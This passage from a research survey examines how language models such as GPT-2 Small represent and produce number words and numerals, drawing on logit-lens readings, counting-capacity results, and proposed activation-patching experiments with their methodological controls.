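Both mechanisms need a signal for the format, which attention heads could copy from earlier in the text. A bare list may not require this copying, since its last token is already a number word. But some prompts in the ablation experiments on GPT-2 Small ended with text such as "Craig born in five. Elizabeth born in". The last token there is "in", so an attention head has to copy the format from an earlier item.

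### Layer readings in GPT-2 Small

Lan and colleagues looked for the layer where the answer appears. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix U to the state h after some layer

scores = U h

and ranks the tokens by score. In GPT-2 Small, an item already in the list usually leads after MLP 8, and the next item leads after MLP 9. This held for 1,531 of the 1,536 numeral prompts, 1,495 of the month prompts and 1,396 of the number-word prompts. Most of the exceptions among number words had "seven" or "ten" as the answer. "Seven" led one layer early. For "ten", the numeral "10" led after MLP 9 and the word took over after MLP 10.

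Bare lists of number words vary more. For "six seven eight nine", "10" leads after MLP 9, and "ten" leads only after MLP 11, the last layer. For "seven eight nine ten", the top three tokens are:

| After | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 7 | thousand | ths | 9 |
| MLP 8 | nine | 11 | 9 |
| MLP 9 | eleven | 11 | twelve |
| MLP 10 | eleven | 11 | twelve |
| MLP 11 | eleven | twelve | 11 |

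Here "11" ranks second after MLP 8, before "eleven" enters the top three, even though the prompt contains no numerals. From MLP 9 onwards, "eleven" ranks above "11". Months show no similar pattern. For "May June July August", the only numerals in the top three at any layer are years such as 2017, which often follow "August" in text.

Head 9.1, the successor head in this circuit, also mixes formats. Lan and colleagues calculated what it would write after attending to a single token:

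| Token | Top three outputs |
|---|---|
| "78" | "79", "80", "81" |
| "six" | "seventh", "eighth", "seven" |
| "August" | "ighth", "eighth", "ninth" |

For "six", the top output has the right number in the wrong format. This suggests that the head determines the number before other components determine the format. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B made similar errors with Roman numerals. Head 9.1 didn't seem to produce month names, but it was the only head that turned a month into the next ordinal word, such as "February" into "third", doing so in 31% of cases.

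But "eighth" ranks above "seven". If the head had determined only the number, "seven" and "7" should both rank above any word for eight. The head seems instead to promote the next few ordinal words, which would leave later components to correct the format and sometimes the number. MLP 9 could do this because it reads the residual stream just after head 9.1 writes to it. For example, it might turn "ninth" into "September", though Lan and colleagues did not test this.

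### Near ties and other limits of the logit lens

There is a duller explanation for why "10" can appear before "ten". The two tokens may simply have similar output vectors. At any layer, the lead of one over the other is

score("ten") − score("10") = h · (w("ten") − w("10"))

where w is a token's output vector. If the two vectors are nearly the same, the lead is usually small and a slight change in the state can reverse it. A model that had only memorised "nine" → "ten" would then also show a high score for "10", since whatever raises one score raises the other. The published readings give the order of the tokens but not their scores, so they can't distinguish a conversion from a near tie.

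The numeral lists count somewhat against this explanation. If similarity alone were responsible, "twelve" should rank near "12" after "8 9 10 11", yet no number word is in the top three at any layer. However, this is only one list, and numerals may score higher in general. In Llama-3, number words appear where numerals are expected, as in the sums where Wu, Yu and colleagues found "three" level with "3" for most of the layers. Either a late format signal or similar vectors could explain this.

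The lens also assumes that intermediate states are already in the form that the output layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the lens, along with its readings being only correlational. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, add three ten-digit numbers. From about layer 24, linear probes recovered the digit the model was about to write with over 80% accuracy, but the lens didn't recover it until layer 30. So the switch after MLP 9 in GPT-2 Small may only show when the next number becomes readable as a token, and the model could have computed it earlier.

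In BLOOM, a multilingual model with no dominant language, Wu, Yu and colleagues found that the tokens closest to the middle-layer states were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. English sentences and their Chinese translations still had similar states in those layers. The lens can only return tokens, so a state that represented ten in no particular format would appear as the nearest token, perhaps "10".

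Researchers sometimes treat different formats of a number as equivalent. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) accepts "11", "eleven" and "eleventh" as signs that a model has computed eleven. This is sensible for studying intermediate results, but it discards the distinction between a number and its format.

### Features for format and language

Research on other kinds of output gives the additive account some support. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined how a model rates texts numerically. In the last MLP layers of the circuits, one group of number-format features was active on every prompt, while a smaller group varied with the prompt and encoded the rating. The additive account predicts this separation, but the result doesn't show that number words have their own format group.

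Choosing a language is a closer parallel, since "ten" and "diez" express the same number just as "ten" and "10" do. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found language-specific features mainly in early and late layers, and the early ones linearly predicted the late ones. Removing the late features for one language and adding those for another moved tokens in the new language considerably higher in the rankings, but getting a perfect prediction usually took further changes. Logit-lens readings in *Language Arithmetics* (2025) also show English tokens early on and tokens of the target language mostly in the very last layers.

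*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found many language-specific neurons in a task about opposites, but no single neuron that controlled the output language. A signal for writing a number as a word may be similarly spread across many neurons. If so, a search for a single neuron that controls the format would fail even if the additive account were right.

For numerals, the last stage seems to be the same across several tasks. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested six open models on counting identical items, copying a number and retrieving one from the text. In each task, the answer appeared at nearly the same late depth in a set of directions tied to the answer tokens. Copying the values along these directions from another run made the model give that run's answer, and ablating the directions removed the answer. The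 experiment doesn't show whether models produce number words in the same way.

### Number words of several tokens

GPT-2 Small could not count past "twenty", even when Lan and colleagues supplied "twenty" or "twenty-" as a start. They put a space before every number word below twenty, because without it the tokenizer splits "eleven" into two tokens and "seventeen" into three. Numerals between 500 and 600 also cause trouble, because the model sometimes predicts "5" as the next token and sometimes a whole number such as "524".

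In principle, a model could do most of the counting from twenty to ninety-nine by repeating the tens word and looking up the next unit. Of the 79 steps, 64 keep the tens word and raise the unit, just as in counting from one to nine, and another 8 add "one" to a bare tens word. Only 7 change the tens word, as from "twenty-nine" to "thirty". The model would therefore get 72 steps right without representing any number above nine.

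A model that works out the whole number first must store the later parts until it is time to write them. Juan and colleagues found something like this for numerals in a Ministral model. They divided the directions that control its answers into 9 that affect the score of the current digit and 23 that do not. When they replaced the number held in the 23 directions with another, the current digit hardly changed, but the model's preference for the next digit reversed. If the two numbers were 47 and 42, the "4" would stay and the second digit would change. The logit lens can't detect these 23 directions because they don't affect the current digit's score.

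Qwen3-4B may retrieve or recompute each digit as it writes it. In the sums Wen and colleagues studied, the states in the first 23 layers grouped by the digit the model had just written, and the next digit abruptly became readable at layer 24. The two findings are compatible if a model stores the number at one token and reads it back at the next. We don't know whether either model does the same with the parts of a number word.

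### Irregular number words and other languages

Languages differ in which part of a number comes first. The number 45 is "fyrtiofem" (forty-five) in Swedish but "femogfyrre" (five-and-forty) in Danish, so a model that writes both languages has to start with the tens in Swedish and the units in Danish.

Many Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, are harder still because they often don't build their number words from recognisable parts. Cathcart (2025), in *Complexity counts*, gives the example of "ikyanve", the Hindi and Urdu word for 91, which doesn't divide into "ek" (one) and "nave" (ninety). The word for 50 looks almost nothing like those for 51 to 58, and 29 is "untis", built on "tis" (thirty). Indo-Aryan languages were decisively more complex than the world's languages as a whole on measures such as the smallest set of parts that can generate all the words from 1 to 99.

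Such words favour a stored table for the writing step, because a model can't produce them by joining a tens word to a unit word. It may need close to 99 separate entries. The model could still use a shared number code to count. However, Cathcart studied the languages and did not test how language models write these words.

*LastWords* (2026) tests the spelling of numbers almost in isolation. It gives models numerals to write as words in six invented languages, which share their basic words but build longer ones differently. The simplest has words only for 1–9, 10, 100 and 1,000, and forms every other number from sums of products of these. The prompts included examples for 1 to 30 and a selection of larger numbers. In one set of results, a coding variant got almost no numbers completely right, and a reasoning variant did very poorly in three of the six languages. The prompt supplied the number,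 so much of the difficulty was probably in constructing the words.

A model can also get the number right but not the language, as when Llama-2-7B continued a Spanish list with a numeral. It is unclear how well these findings carry over to models trained mainly on other languages. Štefánik and colleagues note that their results cover only English-centric models, and that Chinese and Japanese often group large numbers by ten thousands.

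### Counting capacity in four output formats

If a model keeps its count in a state that doesn't depend on the answer's format, it should count equally far whether it answers in digits ("142") or in words ("one hundred forty-two"). Dai and Fan tested this as part of a study of 205 models. They gave each model a string of identical items, such as repeated "a"s separated by commas, and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

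They then asked for the answer as a numeral, in words, as four digits separated by spaces ("0 1 4 2"), or as the last digit alone. Seven model configurations followed the instructions well enough to compare. A dash means the model didn't follow that format.

| Model | Numeral | Words | Spaced digits | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (with reasoning) | 367 | 295 | 297 | at least 479 |
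| GPT-5.4 | 212 | 193 | 212 | 203 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75 | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 42 | 37 | – | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 32 | – | 33 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 32 | – | 8 |

Capacity in words was between 0.80 and 1.28 times the capacity in numerals, with a median of 1.00. Single measurements of the same model can differ by 20–30%, so most of the differences between these two columns mean little.

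On counts beyond its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave an answer exactly 100 too low: in 32 of 47 wrong answers in numerals, 31 of 62 in words and 42 of 58 in spaced digits. For 297 items, it wrote "one hundred ninety-seven". Making the same mistake in all three formats suggests that the error came before the final writing step. But the model reasons at length before answering, so it may have written the wrong number in its reasoning and then copied it. Gemma 4 26B answers immediately, so its mistakes are better evidence on this point. Its most common mistake was an answer ten too low, in 11 of 49 wrong answers in numerals and 14 of 42 in words.

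Some models failed at the writing step. When asked for spaced digits, three of the open models gave answers such as "0 0 0 11", with the right number in the wrong layout. Claude Sonnet 5, which Dai and Fan left out of the comparison, gave the words alone in only 40 of 160 replies. In the rest, it first stated the count as a numeral in a sentence and then converted it to words. GPT-2 Small may do the same conversion internally for "ten".

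Late layers can also overwrite a correct count with a wrong one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes an MLP layer that does this, apparently in response to the prompt's format. Removing the layer's output moved the answer towards the correct count at every length tested.

Dai and Fan's results are what we'd expect if models hold a number in a common form and convert it at the end. We'd expect the same results if that common form were the numeral, because any errors in the numeral would carry over to the word. The models were also counting items, which may work differently from reciting a list.

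## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it describes a model's only mechanism, and which results would fit all three.

| Experiment | Simple association | Shared position code | Shared magnitude code | Fits all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record single neurons | Neurons for "nine" need not respond to "9" | The same neurons respond to "nine", "9" and "September" | The same neurons respond to "nine", "9" and nine objects | A neuron responds to "nine" and promotes "ten" |
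| Swap in a feature for 4 found with numerals | No sensible change in number words | "Nine" acts like "four", and "September" like "April" | "Nine" acts like "four" in counting, sums and comparisons | A feature is active on "4" and "four", but its effect is unknown |
| Remove a component | Any mix of lists may get worse | Number lists, months and letters all get worse | Number lists, sums and set sizes all get worse | Numerals and number words both get worse |
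| Copy the state for 4 into "seven eight nine" | Still "ten", or nonsense | "Five", even if the 4 comes from "April" | "Five", even if the 4 comes from four objects | "Five", after copying the whole final state from "two three four" |

Patching separates the explanations best, and ablation separates them least because one head can hold a separate table for each list. A model could also use several of these mechanisms, such as a position code for reciting lists and a magnitude code for sums.

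### Copying a 4 into "seven eight nine"

*Arithmetic in the Wild* moved totals between sums and calendar questions, and a similar experiment could test recited lists. The prompts would be runs of three consecutive numbers, such as "7 8 9" and "seven eight nine". If the last number ranges from 3 to 11, each format has nine runs, which gives 72 ways to pair a source run with a different destination run. The model should have a single token for every numeral and number word up to twelve, so that it never has to produce one in pieces.

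The researcher first runs distributed alignment search on numerals only to find a number subspace. The search looks in the residual stream at the last number, in the middle layers, for a few directions that should make the model write "5" when copied from "2 3 4" into "7 8 9". The researcher then copies the same directions from "2 3 4" into "seven eight nine". If the two formats share a code, the model should write "five". Since the search used no number words, this result couldn't come from fitting the directions to them.

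Numerals and number words seem to occupy different regions of activation space, so a patch might fail just by moving the state into the wrong one. To allow for this, the researcher can subtract each format's average first:

h = h_w + R Rᵀ[(h_n − μ_n) − (h_w − μ_w)]

Here h_w is the state at "nine", h_n is the state at "4", μ_w and μ_n are the average states over all runs in each format, and the columns of R are the directions the search found. If the patch works without the subtraction, the formats share a state in the strict sense. If it works only with the subtraction, they have parallel arrangements, and later layers must account for the format when they read the number.

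In this design, the source prompt "2 3 4" leads to "5", so if the destination prompt also counts up, an output of "five" could mean that the subspace holds either the current number, 4, or the answer, 5. A destination prompt that counts down would distinguish the two. If the subspace is copied from "2 3 4" into "nine eight seven", which normally leads to "six", the output should be "three" if the subspace holds the current number and "five" if it holds the answer.

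If the patch fails, the cause could be the method, so the experiment also needs patches within each format. These give a simple measure of sharing:

transfer = accuracy of numeral-to-word patches ÷ accuracy of word-to-word patches

Suppose word-to-word patches give the predicted answer 90% of the time. If numeral-to-word patches succeed 81% of the time, the transfer is 0.9 (81/90), which suggests that most of the code is shared. If they succeed no more often than chance, the formats probably have separate codes. But the patches could also fail because the model recovers the original number from the earlier words "seven" and "eight", so the researcher should repeat the test with 2, 3 and 4 copied into all three positions.

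### Copying the format

The next patch changes the format and leaves the number alone. Its directions come from pairs such as "7 8 9" and "seven eight nine", which differ only in format. The test then uses a source with a different number as well, so that every combination predicts a different answer:

| Copied from "2 3 4" into "seven eight nine" | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "ten" |
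| Number only | "five" |
| Format only | "10" |
| Number and format | "5" |

If copying only the format produces "5", the supposed format directions also carry the number. If it changes nothing, the model may be getting the format from the earlier words, so the researcher should patch those too.

A format patch at an early layer could turn "nine" into "9", and the model could then use a stored link from "9" to "10". A patch made after the "next" step would be much better evidence that the model computes the number ten first and its written form afterwards. Researchers can find that point by looking for the layer where changing the current number stops affecting the answer.

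### Invented number names

A prompt could define invented names for the numbers one to nine, with "dax" meaning four and "fep" meaning five, and then list the names for two, three and four. The model should write "fep" next. The training text contains "four five" many times, but it can't contain a sequence that the researcher makes up. Reassigning the names in every prompt keeps any accidental link from helping.

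The definitions must come in a scrambled order. If "fep" came straight after "dax" in the list, the model could get the next name from the order of the list. Induction doesn't help with scrambled definitions, because the word after the earlier "dax" is "means".

The patch works as before. A run that ends with the name for seven would normally continue with the name for eight, but after the researcher copies in the 4 from "2 3 4", it should continue with "fep". That would show that invented names and numerals lead to a common state, and that the model can write the result using a name it has just learned.

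The test would rule out only direct stored links between the names. The model could still translate "dax" into "four", use its stored link from "four" to "five" and translate the result back. The test is also uninformative about a model that can't follow the definitions, so the patches should use only prompts that the model continues correctly.

### Separating position from magnitude

Asking a model which of two numbers is larger doesn't show that it represents magnitude. It could answer that nine is more than six because "nine" comes later in the list of number words, just as it could answer that September comes after June.

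A better question is "Is two dozen more than thirty?" The answer is no, because two dozen is 24. If the researcher copies a 4 from a counting prompt into the state at "two", the answer should become yes, because four dozen is 48. If the model compared 4 itself with thirty, it would still answer no. As another check, the researcher can change thirty to fifty. A copied 4 should then produce no, and a copied 5 should produce yes. Results like these would show that the model also uses the counting state to calculate with amounts.

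Using set size would test magnitude more directly because the source prompt doesn't need a number symbol. The prompt could list "cup, pen, cup, cup, cup" and then ask how many cups there are. There are four cups, but the last is fifth in the list. If the number subspace holds the number of cups, copying it from the end of this prompt into "seven eight nine" should make the model produce "five". If it holds the last object's place, the model should produce "six".

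### Results that would count against each explanation

If patches from numerals to number words worked nearly as well as patches within number words, including when counting down, that would be strong evidence against simple association. It would not rule out the hybrid explanation, in which number words use links stored for numerals, because that explanation predicts the same answers as long as the model converts "nine" to the state for "9" before the patch.

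A shared code would be unlikely if patches worked within each format but failed both from numerals to words and from words to numerals, at every layer and with all three numbers replaced. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should repeat the search with both formats, since a search on numerals alone might miss some of the directions the formats share.

If the cup and dozen patches worked, the code would have to represent more than position. If they failed in a model that answers the unpatched questions correctly, while patches from "April" still produced "five", counting would seem to use position, and the model would need another way to represent amounts.

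### Controls for probes, components and donors

A probe may help to choose the subspace, but it can also memorise its training examples. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with a way to control for this. The researcher would give each number a fixed, arbitrary label and train an identical probe to predict it. If this second probe does as well as the first, the first probe's success shows little about how the model arranges the numbers.

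That is quite likely with only nine numbers, so the researcher should also test both probes on number words. If arbitrary labels learned from numerals carry over to number words, the formats share information about which number is present, but the probe hasn't shown that the numbers are in order.

Random directions are another useful comparison. When Bassi and Tomar replaced the three main directions for quantities such as numeric magnitude and table position, their probes' accuracy fell at least 28 times as much as when they replaced random directions. They point out that this test shows where a probe finds its information, but not whether the model's output depends on it.

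Heads and neurons should be compared with random components from the same layers, so that general damage isn't mistaken for a specific effect. Removing heads one at a time can also show that some heads that seem to be part of the mechanism actually interfere with it. In one of Xu's tests, Pythia 1B had to recall which city a person lives in, and removing five heads that attended strongly to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%.

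Mismatched donors, which end in a different number, control for the possibility that a patch helps only in some general way. A scrambled donor such as "8 1 4" is especially useful because it has a current number but no obvious next one, so patching a subspace for the current number should still produce "five".

Backup components can hide an effect when the researcher removes the number subspace or the heads that write to it. Xu found an example in Pythia 1B on the indirect-object task. Removing one group of heads raised accuracy by 7 points and removing another lowered it by 33, but removing both lowered it by 53 and made the wrong name more probable than the right one. A counting experiment should therefore remove suspected backups together. It should also record how far "ten" leads "nine", because a removal can greatly shrink that lead without changing the top answer.

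### Patches that open an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch can produce the predicted answer through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden values:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. h₁ also contains the input but does not affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we copy from a run with input 4 into a run with input 9, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (9, 0, 9) to (6.5, −2.5, 9), and the output becomes 2 × (−2.5) + 9 = 4, which is the predicted answer even though the patch did not change h₃.

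Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used alignment search to find two directions that carry the order of the names, one inside the MLP of layer 8 and one in the residual stream just after it. At each location, they ran three separate patches, copying the direction, the direction without the part that can't affect the answer, and the entire activation. For the residual stream, they could only approximate the second patch, by keeping the part of the direction that the main name-writing heads read. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead. Values above 100% mean that the wrong name was ahead on average.

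| Location | Full direction | Without the disconnected part | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP | 47% | 14% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 141% | 128% | 124% |

Most of the effect inside the MLP came from combining the disconnected part with the rest. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers write at a token passes through it.

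*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling this an illusion. It shows that the test rejects even h₃, the direction that both sides agree is right. Part of this direction cancels out at the output, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. In the example above, the output would be 8 instead of 4. A network's real representations can partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so failing the test doesn't prove that a subspace is spurious.

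In their own experiments on the names, Wu, Geiger and colleagues got an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% inside the MLP. They regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything there. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a small effect still matters, since several components with small effects could together change the answer. Despite this disagreement, both groups have their best evidence in the residual stream.

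The reply also criticises a separate experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts and predicted the source prompt's own answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that almost any model would pass such a test, and ask for many training examples and separate test examples. The countdown prompts and the switch to number words are meant to address these objections.

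### Parasite features

Searching in the residual stream reduces the danger, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that can still occur there. Suppose one direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated one controls whether the model writes "is" or "are". A direction at 45 degrees to both would connect them, so copying along it from a sentence about a woman could make the model write "are". The researchers trained an alignment on this absurd rule in Pythia 1B, and the alignment controlled the verb.

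Their other example is harder to recognise as spurious. In two-digit addition, a model might store a "carry" that records whether the units add up to more than nine. Earlier work had failed to find one in Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary alignment search, which only rotates the activations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which can also stretch and mix two of the rotated directions. With it, they found a feature that raised or lowered answers by ten, as a carry should. But when they removed those two directions from the model, its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the feature was spurious, though not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

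In counting, a parasite could connect a direction that separates runs ending in 4 from runs ending in 9 with an unrelated direction that raises the score of "five". One check is to remove the subspace, which should make counting much worse if the model uses it. Another is to see where unpatched prompts lie. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues studied a genuine feature for singular and plural subjects, ordinary prompts already lay in the region that produced their own answers. For the parasites, ordinary prompts lay in a neutral region, and only the patch moved them out of it.

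### Maps that fit any algorithm

More flexible maps make the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof requires each input to produce a distinct internal state and every output to be reachable from some state. A sufficiently complicated map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

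In practice, their non-linear maps achieved near-perfect interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task in Pythia models with random, untrained weights. These maps also fitted trained models too small to do the task. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own improvement and neared perfect only once training had finished.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map will work on new examples. When the researchers tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives another reason to prefer linear maps: there was no known variable that a pretrained large language model both uses and stores non-linearly. Number cycles are compatible with this, because a circle fits in a two-dimensional linear subspace.

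For the counting experiment, the safest choice is a plain rotation with few dimensions. The researcher should also run the search on an untrained copy of the model and on a false rule, such as one in which 4 leads to 8 and 9 leads to 3. If the search fits the false rule as well as the true one, a high score for the true rule is very weak evidence for that rule.

### Conditions for a full account

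Even a successful number patch would explain only part of how a model gets from "nine" to "ten". A full account needs separate tests of how the model reads the number, advances it and writes the result.

| Condition | Reading | "Next" | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located | The layer and token where "nine" and "9" reach a common state | The components that turn the state for nine into the state for ten | The components that combine ten with the right format |
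| Necessary | Without it, the model can't tell which number it has read | Without it, the model knows the current number but can't advance it | Without it, the number is right but the word is wrong |
| Sufficient | Copying its result from "4" makes "nine" count as four | It still advances the number when averages replace other components in its layers | Given ten and a format, it produces "ten", "10" or "tenth" |
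| General | It also works for ordinal words, other languages and invented names | It advances numbers that came from any of these formats | It also works for words of several tokens, such as "twenty-two" |

The account should also hold in more than one model. Xu compared four tasks in three models of similar size, and no two of the twelve combinations depended on the same type of head to a similar degree. A replication should therefore repeat the patches and test the same predictions in each new model, but it need not find the same components.
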